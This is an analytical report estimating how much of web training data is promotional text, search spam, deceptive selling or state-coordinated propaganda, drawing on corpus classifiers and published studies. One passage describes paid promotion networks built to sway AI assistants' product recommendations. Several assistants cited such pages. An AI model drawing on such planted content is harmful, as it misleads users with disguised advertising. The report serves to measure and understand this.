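The HPLT classifier was trained on a multilingual successor to CORE, so its labels can be traced back to human judgements. Its F1 scores average 77 percent in the languages of its training data and 66 percent in others. These averages don't measure how often the classifier mistakes a plain description for a sales page, which someone would need to know to correct the 10.8 percent. Oepen and colleagues retrained the classifier for HPLT 3.0, so the earlier scores may not apply to their figures.

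WebOrganizer labels pages with a classifier that Wettig and colleagues trained on language models' labels, first on a million pages labelled by a small Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the classifier on pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident. It assigned the same format as the large model to 91.8 percent of these pages overall, and to 80.5 percent for the worst format.

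The classifier matched the large model on 91.8 percent of the confident pages, which made up 79 percent of the test set. That is about 73 percent of all test pages. Its performance on the other 21 percent, the difficult pages, is unknown. These probably include many promotional pages, such as company blogs that could be either advice or marketing.

Errors of this size on clear cases wouldn't change the promotional total very much. Suppose the classifier caught 85 percent of the text in the four promotional formats and wrongly added 2 percent of everything else. The Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the total from 18.8 to about 20 percent. If the classifier wrongly added 5 percent of everything else, the correction would lower the total to about 17 percent. Confusing a press release with a product page doesn't affect the total, because it includes both. A larger risk is that Llama's labels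 separate promotional text from other text differently than people would, and testing the classifier against those labels can't detect that.

The same problem affects propella-1, whose reference labels came from Gemini 3 Pro. Its largest version scored about 0.78 on a combined measure of agreement across 17 properties. For scales such as commercial bias, that measure uses quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-level scale, a rating one level off receives a sixteenth of the penalty for a rating four levels off.

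This is a sensible way to score ratings on a scale, but it only lightly penalizes the errors that most affect a count. Suppose 20 percent of the pages in a corpus are moderately commercial, 10 percent heavily commercial and 10 percent pure marketing. A model that rated half of the moderate pages as heavy could still score well, because each error is small, but it would raise the share of pages rated heavy or above from 20 to 30 percent.

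### Why the estimates differ

The table sets the estimates side by side. HPLT 3.0 is compared in the seven languages named above.

| What was counted | Corpus | Unit | Source of the labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Page, News (Org.), Spam / Ads and About (Org.), by Wettig and colleagues | Cleaned English Common Crawl | Tokens | Classifier trained on Llama's labels | 18.8% |
| The same four formats plus listicles and user reviews | Same | Tokens | Same | 23.8% |
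| Informational Persuasion, by Burchell and colleagues | HPLT v2, English | Documents | Classifier trained on human labels | 10.8–34.4% |
| Informational Persuasion and Opinion | Same | Documents | Same | 16.2–39.8% |
| Informational Persuasion, by Oepen and colleagues | HPLT 3.0, seven European languages | Documents | Retrained version of the same classifier | 31–37% |
| Commercial bias, by Idahl and colleagues | FineWeb-2, six European languages | Documents | Model trained on language models' labels | Varies widely by language |

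The WebOrganizer figures fall inside the HPLT v2 ranges, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the ranges are wide and the two schemes count different pages. A newspaper editorial counts as Informational Persuasion in HPLT v2 but doesn't fall under any of WebOrganizer's promotional formats. A company's announcement of its new chief executive counts as News (Org.) in WebOrganizer, but the HPLT classifier might well classify it as news, under Narrative.

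Part of the gap between WebOrganizer and HPLT 3.0 could arise because one counts tokens and the other counts pages. If promotional pages are on average half as long as other pages, 18.8 percent of tokens corresponds to about 32 percent of pages, which is within the range for the seven European languages. Confirming this would require the page lengths for each format.

The balance between Informational Persuasion and Opinion depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In the English part of HPLT v2, twice as many documents belong only to Informational Persuasion as only to Opinion. Myntti and colleagues counted tokens in a less thoroughly cleaned version and found 421 billion for Informational Persuasion and 416 billion for Opinion. Opinion pages are probably longer, as one would expect of sermons and essays. The token counts need some caution, however, because the subregister for descriptions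 of a thing or person has 781 billion tokens, while its parent register has 695 billion, possibly because the parent register's count leaves out mixed documents.

Cleaning a web crawl changes its mix of text. Wettig and colleagues discarded 88 percent of their starting tokens, so their 18.8 percent figure applies to the remaining text and may not hold for the raw crawl. They skipped a common filter that removes sites such as Wikipedia so that developers can add them separately. Their corpus therefore keeps some encyclopedia text that other cleaned corpora lack, which slightly lowers the promotional share.

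Burchell and colleagues filtered the recommended version of HPLT v2 by different rules, dropping documents shorter than 500 characters, documents with very short segments, sites on a list of adult pages, and pages whose owners had disallowed crawling. Common Crawl supplied about 60 percent of the final text. Most of the crawls date from 2012 to 2022, so the corpus contains very little marketing written with chatbots, and a count of recent pages could come out differently.

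Removing duplicates seems to have had a large effect in HPLT 3.0. The most frequent subregisters changed from narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles in the previous version to news reports and descriptions with intent to sell. Oepen and colleagues think this is probably because they removed near-identical documents across all crawls at once, while the earlier team handled each crawl or collection separately. The same encyclopedia article can appear almost unchanged in many crawls, so keeping only one copy reduces the share of encyclopedia text. The share of Esperanto documents from Wikipedia, for example, fell from 66 to 40 percent.

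Deduplication appears to have increased the share of sales text, at least in several languages, even though shops copy many product descriptions from one another. Shop pages may survive deduplication more often because they change more between crawls, as prices and stock are updated, or because new pages replace old ones. The new version also uses more recent crawls and a retrained classifier, which may explain part of the increase.

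English was an exception to the general pattern of registers, with descriptions of a thing or person making up 33 percent of a random sample of its documents. English may really have more reference material than Czech or Danish, but some of the difference could come from repeated copies. For English, Russian and Chinese, Oepen and colleagues still removed duplicates one crawl at a time to save computing time, so copies remain in the English data. It would be premature to conclude that English speakers write less promotion.

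The differences between languages extend beyond Europe. Narrative accounts for 84 percent of Nepali documents and 77 percent of Somali and Bengali ones, mainly because so much of the text is news. If each of these documents has only one register, no more than 16 percent of the Nepali documents could be informational persuasion. A share measured in a single language, such as English, is therefore weak evidence about the web as a whole.

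Researchers could separate some of these causes using public data. Idahl and colleagues released commercial bias ratings for about 695 million German and Finnish documents from HPLT 3.0, each with its document's identifier. The same corpus has register labels, so researchers could match the two sets and count how many of the German pages labelled as informational persuasion are also rated as heavily commercial. Because the pages would be identical, any disagreement would come from the definitions and the classifiers, not from the crawl or the cleaning.

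### Argument in blogs, comments and nonfiction

The promotional totals leave out most political and religious persuasion because WebOrganizer has no format for argument. An editorial goes under Nonfiction Writing, a campaigner's post usually under Personal Blog, and a dispute about abortion under Comment Section. These three formats contain 37.8 percent of the tokens, twice as much as the four promotional formats, but most of that text isn't advocacy. They also include holiday diaries, obituaries and discussions of football matches.

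WebOrganizer's topic labels give a rough idea of how much web text could be open persuasion. Wettig and colleagues labeled every page by topic as well as format, using a second classifier for topics that matched 93.5 percent of Llama's confident labels. Politics, which includes social issues, campaigns and activism, made up 7.9 percent of the tokens and Religion made up 4.8 percent, for a total of 12.7 percent.

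Topic and format were only weakly related. On a scale from 0, for no relationship, to 1, the overlap between them was about 0.10. If they were completely unrelated, 37.8 percent of the political and religious text would be in blogs, comments and nonfiction:

0.127 × 0.378 = 0.048, or 4.8 percent of all tokens

This figure is probably somewhat too low, because political texts are more often editorials than recipes or product pages. But some texts about politics or religion aren't persuasive, such as a blogger's explanation of how postal votes are counted or a parish's flower rota.

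A more cautious approach is to count every political and religious page as persuasion, whatever its format, and to assume that the promotional total includes none of them. That gives 18.8 + 12.7, or 31.5 percent of tokens. Adding listicles and user reviews raises the total to 36.5 percent. Both figures overstate political and religious persuasion because they include straightforward news reports about elections and scholarly articles about scripture.

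The topic and format labels still miss persuasion on other subjects. A post urging readers to give up carbohydrates is labeled as health, and one urging them to buy gold is labeled as finance. If the count starts at 31.5 percent, another 18.5 percent of tokens would have to be persuasive for the total to reach half. That is 27 percent of the remaining text, which includes ordinary news, tutorials, fiction and academic writing. Such a share isn't impossible, particularly if many personal blogs are trying to persuade readers, but the labels can't show whether it is that high.

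The HPLT scheme handles argument better because it has a register for opinion, but it still puts some argument in other registers. A forum dispute about immigration counts as Interactive Discussion, which makes up 6.5 percent of English documents and also includes practical advice, such as how to repair a dishwasher. A blog post that describes a bad hospital stay to argue for a change in the law may be labeled Narrative, which makes up 18.1 percent. Pages in these two registers count toward the range of 16.2 to 39.8 percent only if they also got a second label.

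Religious writing is a small part of the English web but dominates the text available in some other languages. Religious blogs and sermons make up 34 percent of the Sanskrit documents in HPLT 3.0. In up to 25 of its language datasets, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. The figure is 98 percent for Chokwe, which is spoken mainly in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of these pages are translations of scripture. Others are probably missionary writing, since the name of the Jehovah's Witnesses is among the most frequent phrases in the Tswana and Pedi data. Most of the persuasion in a model's training text for these languages may therefore be religious, with hardly any advertising.

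## How much is search spam or deceptive selling

About one English web page in seven was search spam in 2004, when researchers read a random sample of pages from a search engine's crawl. No one appears to have done a comparable hand count of a recent crawl. Later figures range from 2 to 81 percent, mainly because researchers counted different things, such as websites, search results or pages with a particular kind of link. Deceptive selling is even harder to count, and the best figures come from narrow settings such as shopping sites and campaign emails.

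### How search spam works

A page can be optimised for search engines without being spam. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80 percent of web pages use some form of search engine optimisation. Optimisation can help visitors, as when a museum puts its opening hours in a page title.

In keyword stuffing, a spammer adds popular words to a page so that it matches more searches. Stuffing often shows in the text. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) found that pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely than not to be spam. Every sampled page whose words averaged ten letters was spam, because spammers had run words together ("freepictures") to match searches typed without the space. Spammers also put keywords where only the search engine reads them, such as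 in the description attached to an image. Extraction software probably drops most of these, so a corpus can include a stuffed page without the evidence of stuffing.

Link farms are harder to recognise from their text. Their pages look plausible, with text that is often copied or machine-generated (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010, *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*), and the pattern that identifies them is in their links. Crawlers can get stuck in link farms, and *Paper Summary*, a blog post about the Mozilla Foundation's report on Common Crawl, gives this as one reason Common Crawl doesn't simply make its crawls bigger. A larger crawl has to include lower-quality addresses, many of which are spam.

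Bevendorff and colleagues also used links to detect affiliate marketing, matching the links on each page against the address patterns of nine affiliate networks, such as Amazon's. A review can earn commissions without being spam, since some sites that earn them test the products. The spam sites in the study published lists of products with no real editorial content, and some displayed only Amazon search results. A few had probably been ordinary websites until someone bought or hijacked them, which a reader could discover only by looking up the site's history.

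Mass-produced pages are the hardest to recognise one at a time. Kilgarriff and Suchomel's *Web spam* describes spammers who replaced words with synonyms so that software would not detect the copies. Other spammers seem to have padded their text with rare words from dictionaries, such as "lethiferous" (deadly) on a page about haemorrhoids. The paper also describes content farms, which pay people badly to write many coherent articles whose main purpose is to bring visitors to advertising.

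Machine-generated websites are easier to detect from several pages than from one. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text. Its program missed about 15 percent of such sites in a test set when it classified each site from a single page, and 1.5 percent when it used 15 pages per site.

### Counts of spam in crawls

The table lists the main estimates. ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb22 are large collections of web pages for research on search engines.

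| Sample | What was counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,168 English pages from Microsoft's search crawl, 2004 | Spam pages | 13.8% | Ntoulas and colleagues |
| 7,473 hosts in the .uk domain, 2006 | Spam hosts | 26% | Kilgarriff and Suchomel |
| 6,479 hosts in the .uk domain, 2007 | Spam hosts | 6% | Kilgarriff and Suchomel |
| 1,217 top-ten results from ClueWeb09, judged by two groups | Spam and junk pages | 81% and 63% | Cormack and colleagues |
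| 79 million English pages from ClueWeb22 | Pages with affiliate links | 2.35% | Bevendorff and colleagues |
| Top-20 results for 7,392 product searches, 2022–2023 | Pages with affiliate links | 29–42% | Bevendorff and colleagues |

The 2004 estimate is the most useful for a whole crawl. Ntoulas and colleagues drew English pages at random from a collection of 105 million and inspected every page in the sample. They counted a page as spam if its maker created it only to raise its search ranking, or that of related pages, without making it more useful to readers. The collection came from Microsoft's crawler, which favoured well-connected pages and already avoided some spam, so the share of spam on the web was probably higher.

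Spam was spread unevenly. In separate samples, about 70 percent of pages in the .biz domain were spam and about 35 percent in .us, while the sample from .edu, which American universities use, contained none. About 25 percent of French pages and 22 percent of German pages were spam. A crawl with more university pages and fewer .biz pages would have produced a much lower estimate for the same web.

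The spam share was also higher among longer pages, because keyword stuffing adds words. Spam may therefore have made up more than 13.8 percent of the English text when measured in tokens. Product pages, by contrast, tend to make up a smaller share by tokens than by pages.

Ntoulas and colleagues then built a classifier that caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 others. Counting the flagged pages would have given a spam share of 13.0 percent, close to the true share. But in a crawl with 2 percent spam, the same error rates would give about 3 percent.

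Volunteers labelled 26 percent of hosts as spam in *WEBSPAM-UK2006*, a British collection of pages downloaded in May 2006, and 6 percent in a new set from a crawl in May 2007. Kilgarriff and Suchomel attribute the drop to sampling. Only the 2007 hosts were a uniform random sample of the crawl, so 6 percent is the better figure. It is a share of hosts and can't be compared directly with the 13.8 percent figure for pages, because a spam host can have a few pages or millions.

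Kilgarriff and Suchomel compared two English corpora collected in the same way in 2008 and 2012. They listed the 100 dictionary words whose frequency had risen most, and nearly all were strongly associated with spam. "Jewelries" went from 35 occurrences to 18,012, and "hemorrhoid" from 181 to 57,951. The 2012 corpus was larger, but even relative to its size, "jewelries" was over 100 times as common. This is good evidence that spam grew, but it doesn't show how common spam was, because the method picks out the words that changed most.

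Kilgarriff and Suchomel also had trouble deciding what was spam. Most of the examples they checked fell between marketing and gibberish. One passage about Moroccan hair oil was respectable English, but its sentences appeared in a different order on many other pages. Someone who saw only one of these pages would probably have called it an advertisement.

The research collection ClueWeb09 comes with a spam score for each of its 504 million English pages, but these scores don't measure how much of the collection is spam. Each score is a percentile rank from 0 to 99, with the most spam-like pages at 0. In *Waterloo Spam Rankings for the ClueWeb09 Dataset*, Cormack advises anyone who wants a simple label to treat pages scoring below 70 as spam. Because the scores are percentile ranks, this rule labels about 70 percent of the collection as spam regardless of how much spam it contains.

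The 2.2 percent for Spam / Ads in Wettig and colleagues' cleaned Common Crawl text looks low against these figures. If 13.8 percent of the 1.64 trillion tokens they started with had been spam, or about 226 billion tokens, their cleaning would have had to remove 98 percent of it to leave the roughly 4 billion under that label. It removed 88 percent of all text. Rules against repetition and odd formatting might remove that much of the spam made up of keyword lists, but they would probably miss fluent content-farm articles, so some of the surviving spam is probably under other labels, such as Listicle or Product Page. The starting crawl may also have contained less spam than Microsoft's did in 2004.

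### Search results and what people read

Spammers write pages for particular searches, so the share of spam can be far higher in search results than in the crawl behind them. Cormack and colleagues saw this when they tried simple search programs on ClueWeb09. One group ran 67 of its own searches, such as "star wars" and "money", and classed 81 percent of the results as spam. A second group, with different searches and a different program, found 63 percent. In a smaller selection of about 50 million pages, the figures were 64 and 46 percent.

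Both groups defined spam broadly, counting useless pages even if nobody meant to deceive. Their programs ranked pages by their words alone and ignored links, which made them easier to fool than a commercial search engine of the time would presumably have been. Cormack and colleagues trained one of their spam filters by labelling all the top results for 1,000 popular searches as spam without reading them.

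Bevendorff and colleagues make it possible to compare a collection with search results using one definition. They collected the top 20 results for searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" repeatedly from August 2022 to September 2023. Pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of results from Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and 42 percent from Bing. They made up only 2.35 percent of ClueWeb22, whose pages come from the most popular part of the web. The difference can be expressed as a ratio of odds, in which *r* is the share in the results and *c* the share in the collection:

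ratio = [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)]

This gives a ratio of about 17 for Google and 30 for Bing. Much of the gap comes from the searches, because people who type "best headphones" want reviews, and reviews often have affiliate links. ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches ClueWeb22 by matching words alone, returned affiliate pages 18 percent of the time, for a ratio of about 9. The rest may be due to search engine optimisation, or to Google and Bing recognising reviews better or searching a larger set of pages.

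Outright spam was less common than affiliate links. Bevendorff and colleagues classified the sites that appeared most often in the search results and judged 4 of 45 to be spam for Google and 14 of 62 for Bing. Another 7 sites for Google and 9 for Bing were review farms, which publish low-effort product lists and some superficial editorial content. The two people who classified the sites sometimes disagreed about whether one was a magazine, a review farm or spam, and settled these cases in the site's favour.

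The share also changed from month to month. Spam sites often vanished after Google updated its ranking, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again. A more recent study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), covered three of Google's general ranking updates and two aimed at spam, and found no large effect on the average quality of the domains in Google's results. Google placed a low-quality warning on 0.021 percent of the searches in the study's first round and 0.015 percent in the second. The warnings later disappeared, but many of the same searches still returned poor results, so counting warnings is a bad way to measure spam.

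Search results can have a smaller share of questionable pages than a crawl. He and Govindan classified 20.9 percent of sites in Common Crawl from the first seven months of 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. The share was 13.6 percent among sites in Bing's results for how-to searches. Those searches date from 2025, when there was less machine-written text, which could explain part of the gap.

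He and Govindan found that machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. The machine-written sites also do less to attract regular readers and seem to earn money from single visits, and many of them share an owner. These features are common in search spam, but a machine-written site is not necessarily spam. A plumber, for example, may use a chatbot to write an accurate page about boiler repairs. He and Govindan didn't count how many of the sites existed only as search spam.

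Counting clicks instead of results would probably raise the affiliate share of product searches, because Bevendorff and colleagues found that pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average. But product searches lead to only a small part of what most people read. If someone opens 100 pages in a week, two of them from Bing searches for product reviews, those searches would lead them to fewer than one affiliate page on average.

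AI assistants now read some web pages for people, and companies sell ways to influence these assistants. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor, then traced other accounts that promoted the same clients as the vendor's accounts. They identified 1,985 accounts on three platforms and 466,357 articles that were probably paid promotion. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 96 percent promoted ordinary products and services, whereas older Chinese search spam mostly advertised things like gambling and counterfeit goods.

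The accounts on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had a median of nine followers, so few people probably read the articles there. Nine AI assistants still cited pages from the network when Tang and colleagues asked them for product recommendations. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the cited pages that could be retrieved came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts, and the higher one includes any page that names the client, even genuine coverage. Tang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the network was trying to influence, so the figures would be lower for questions in general.

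### Unnatural text in cleaned corpora

Some recent evidence comes from people who read samples of training data. Burchell and colleagues report that readers of the HPLT v2 dataset, who saw at least 200 documents in each language, judged about 10 percent unnatural on average. The share ranged from zero in Bengali and 2 percent in German to 25 percent in Chinese and 28 percent in Asturian, a language of northern Spain. In English it was 13 percent, with a margin of error of about five points.

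"Unnatural" covers more than spam. Annotators reported clumsy advertisements and lists of goods and services, but also leftover Wikipedia formatting and pages that were mostly menus. The category also misses a lot of spam, since a well-written content-farm article looks natural. For longer documents, annotators saw only two 500-character extracts, without the page's address or links, so they couldn't have spotted a link farm.

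The documents came in equal numbers from older and newer Common Crawl data and from older and newer crawls by the Internet Archive. The newer Common Crawl text, from 2017 to 2020, had about half the rate of the other three groups. Given the overall average of 10 percent, that works out to roughly 6 percent for the newer Common Crawl text and 11 percent for the rest. The difference is clear only when all the languages are combined, because annotators read only 50 documents per group in most languages.

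Oepen and colleagues repeated the exercise for HPLT 3.0 and put the English rate between 0 and 5 percent. The new corpus draws on many more recent crawls, which may have reduced the spam. Annotators could also now mark leftover menus and cut-off text as "artifacts", and did so for 29 to 43 percent of English documents. They may have marked some texts this way that earlier annotators would have called unnatural.

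The judgement also depends heavily on the annotator. One Czech annotator marked 34 percent of texts as unnatural and another marked 1 percent. That gap is larger than most of the differences between languages, so the figures for single languages are weak evidence of how much spam each one has.

### Deceptive selling in shops and campaign emails

Search spam mainly deceives search engines, while deceptive selling targets customers. Researchers have counted deceptive selling most directly in online shops. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used an automated browser to visit about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 popular shopping sites. They looked for dark patterns, designs that push or trick users into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero.

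"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 examples of manipulative design on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11 percent of the sites studied. Most of the examples pressured or steered shoppers in ways that may not involve a lie, such as a message that stock is running low. Outright deception appeared on 183 sites, or fewer than 2 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because the study analysed text and would have missed tricks that depend on colour or layout.

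In January 2023 the European Commission reported that it and national consumer authorities had checked 399 online shops for fake countdown timers, hidden information and designs that steer customers towards certain choices. They found at least one of these on 148 sites, or 37 percent. The increase from 11 percent doesn't show that shops became more manipulative, because the officials used a different list of practices and can notice things that a program misses.

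Manipulative wording is much more common in American campaign emails. For *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 senders during the 2020 election cycle. To get people to open its emails, the median active sender used sensational clickbait in 37 percent of them and deceptive tactics, such as a subject line that makes the email look like part of an existing conversation, in 5 percent.

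Those medians describe a typical sender, not the share of all emails that use a tactic. Suppose one campaign sends 100 emails and uses a tactic in none of them, a second sends 100 and uses it in 5, and a third sends 1,000 and uses it in 500. The median sender uses the tactic in 5 percent of its emails, but 42 percent of all the emails contain it.

Neither study supports an estimate for the web as a whole. Mathur and colleagues chose shops because they sell things and campaigns because they ask for votes and money. A site about birdwatching or tax law has less reason to do either, and most campaign emails are not on the web. If a tenth of all websites were shops and 11 percent of those shops used dark patterns, they would make up about 1 percent of websites, and the rate among the other sites would still be unknown.

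The shop figures can't be applied to training data either. One countdown timer puts a whole shop in the 11 percent, although the timer may be a dozen words on a site with thousands of pages. Many timers and pop-ups would also be missing from the training text, because a script adds them in the browser after the page arrives. Common Crawl doesn't load pages in a browser, so it captures little of the text that scripts produce (He and Govindan).

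## How much is propaganda or state media

State-run and state-funded news outlets supply about one in 500 English pages in a large training corpus, but more than one in six Uyghur pages. About one in 60 Chinese documents shares long passages with text that the Chinese state scripted or distributed. Researchers got the English and Uyghur figures by checking each page's address against a list of outlets, and the Chinese figure by comparing each document's wording with known state text. Neither method measures propaganda directly, and the two give very different results for Chinese.

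### Counting pages by outlet

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) built the WorldStateMedia dataset from FineWeb, an English training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates media companies by funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each company's stations and newspapers, then checked them by hand. Finally, they extracted every page in the two corpora from the resulting 1,183 addresses.

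Li and colleagues dropped countries and languages with few pages, which left 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half of these are repeat captures of the same address in different crawls. The dataset covers every kind of state media, from public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, to government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. They reduced State Media Monitor's seven ratings to two, "independent" and "controlled".

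State media of both kinds made up 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6 percent in early 2017. Over the whole period, the part that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. This sounds like a flood of government messaging, but multiplying the two sets of figures gives a calmer picture:

controlled outlets in 2013 = 0.36 × 0.39 = 0.14 percent of all English pages

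controlled outlets in 2025 = 0.19 × 0.93 = 0.18 percent of all English pages

Pages from controlled outlets rose only slightly as a share of the corpus, while those from independent outlets fell from about 0.22 percent to 0.01 percent.

Most of the change happened in two periods. Between two crawls about a month apart in 2016, the controlled share rose from 36 to 60 percent. Li and colleagues found that the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. The crawler probably began to fetch more of the governments' sites, since governments are unlikely to have doubled their output in a month.

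The other change began in early 2024. The controlled share rose from about 70 percent in the last crawl of 2023 to 81 percent in the next one and 93 percent by the middle of 2025. This time the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues infer from these counts that independent publishers were opting out of the crawls, which is usually done through robots.txt. An outlet that opts out can still publish as much as before, and people can still read it, but its new articles no longer reach the corpus.

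State-controlled outlets have less reason to opt out. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, point out that these outlets haven't faced the financial pressure that has weakened the press in democracies, and that they often don't charge readers. A government that wants its message to spread loses nothing when an AI company copies its articles for free, unlike a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

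The shares are much higher in some smaller languages. The table shows what share of FineWeb-2 pages come from state media, and how much of that share comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages in the corpus | From state media | Part from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
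| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur share is only about 30,000 pages, while the Arabic share is over three million. A single busy outlet can dominate a language that has few other websites. In Scottish Gaelic and Nynorsk, the state media pages all come from independent outlets, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean a government controls what people read. The remaining Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian pages come mostly or entirely from unrated outlets.

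The outlet method also misses states that broadcast mainly on radio and television, such as India, and it may miss early articles from outlets that have since changed their web address. Li and colleagues didn't calculate state media's share of news, but they suggest it would be more informative than the share of all pages, because product pages and recipes don't compete with state media on political subjects.

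### Which outlets count as controlled

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to all the crawls, although an outlet's rating can change from year to year. Because the labels are fixed, a trend can only come from changes in the number of pages. The disadvantage is that an article from 2014 gets the label its publisher received in 2025.

This matters most for the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor rated the agency independent until 2024 and controlled in 2025, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled in every figure above. The agency has roughly 9.2 million English pages, more than the 8.3 million from all the Russian outlets combined.

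When Li and colleagues used ratings from 2022 instead, the controlled share rose from 33 to 82 percent. This rise is nearly as steep, but the latest figure is 11 points lower.

Al Jazeera also counts as controlled, and Qatar's outlets supply 3.6 million English pages, compared with 2.4 million from China's. The rating describes who can control an outlet, and Li and colleagues say they make no judgement about whether its reporting is true. Some readers would still object to putting Al Jazeera or Voice of America in the same category as RT.

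The rating also does not describe individual articles. One sample article in the dataset, from the South African news site IOL, announces an album by the Afrobeats singer Davido. It counts as controlled state media, as do all 3.75 million English pages from South African outlets. Many of these pages are probably ordinary news, sport and entertainment.

### Matching state-written text

Waight and colleagues looked for state text by its wording in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from cleaned versions of Common Crawl. They compared these documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 423,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had linked to scripts from the central authorities. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

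Their program split each document into words and listed every sequence of five consecutive words. It then measured how far the list for a web document overlapped with the list for a state article, using a score called cosine similarity that runs from 0 to 1. If no sequence occurs twice in either text, the score is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the document × sequences in the article)

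A 400-word article contains 396 five-word sequences, because a new one starts at every word except the last four. A 1,000-word web page contains 996. If the page copies a passage of 154 words from the article, the two share 150 sequences, and the similarity score is 150 ÷ √(996 × 396), or 0.24. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, so this page would qualify. Copying about 130 words would have been enough.

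The cut-off works poorly for very short and very long pages. A 150-word page would match the same article if they shared a passage of about 53 words, which could consist of just a few stock party phrases. A page of more than about 10,000 words would not match even if it contained the whole article.

Two research assistants checked the cut-off by reading pairs of documents and judging whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one found copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent. Across all the pairs they agreed 88 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, which is high compared with the figures for labelling persuasion techniques.

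The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent. It was highest for documents that mentioned plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

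A model that learns from this corpus is therefore trained on far more state-coordinated text about party meetings than you would expect from the overall figure of 1.64 percent. That figure is a share of documents, and most of the matched documents only partly overlap with a state article. Many are web pages that combine several unrelated items, so the state-written share of the words could be well below 1.64 percent.

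But the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese state writes. Waight and colleagues also compared a sample of CulturaX with about seven million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news. They found more matches, including on subjects such as football, because these outlets cover much besides politics.

### Why lists of outlets miss state text

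The two methods seem to give inconsistent results for Chinese, with 0.2 percent based on outlets and 1.64 percent based on wording, an eightfold difference. The gap is even larger for text from mainland China. The Chinese outlets on Li and colleagues' list together supply only 419,000 pages in languages other than English, which is at most 0.07 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. Most of the other state media pages in Chinese probably come from Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

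Differences between the corpora may explain some of the gap, since CulturaX and FineWeb-2 cover different crawls and use different filters. The match rate also varies within CulturaX, but by much less than eightfold. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*, a web page that accompanies the study, the highest rate was 2.1 percent, in the mC4 collection.

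Most of the gap probably arises because state text spreads well beyond the outlets that first publish it. Waight and colleagues checked the matched documents' web addresses against a list of Chinese government domains and 3,383 mainland news sites. That list is nearly three times as long as the one Li and colleagues used for the whole world, but only 12.2 percent of the matches came from it. The others were spread so widely that the ten domains with the most matches account for less than 1 percent of the total.

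The share that even this longer list would find is easy to work out:

matches on known government and news domains = 0.122 × 1.64 = 0.20 percent of Chinese documents

matches elsewhere = 1.64 − 0.20 = 1.44 percent

The first result equals Li and colleagues' figure by coincidence. Their figure counts all the pages of certain outlets, regardless of content. The calculation still shows how much an outlet list can miss within a single corpus.

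The same list would also catch a lot of other text. Government and news domains supply 7.64 percent of the Chinese documents, and only about 2.6 percent of those documents match a state-coordinated article. The rest include court notices, share prices and celebrity news, as well as state messages missing from the two reference collections.

The ten domains with the most matches include party newspapers, but also the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think that standard official language has spread across the Chinese internet, partly without direct orders. Some of these sites may also be search spam that uses copied state news as filler to attract traffic.

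Research on Russian propaganda offers some evidence of the same problem. *SWARM* (2026) searched the web for 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages and recorded whether each page supported the narrative. Only 15 percent of the pages in the final dataset were on a blocklist of Russian propaganda sites, and 9 percent had a .ru address. Some of the other pages reject the narratives, so 85 percent is not the share of propaganda that the blocklist missed. But a search limited to .ru addresses would have found very little of this material.

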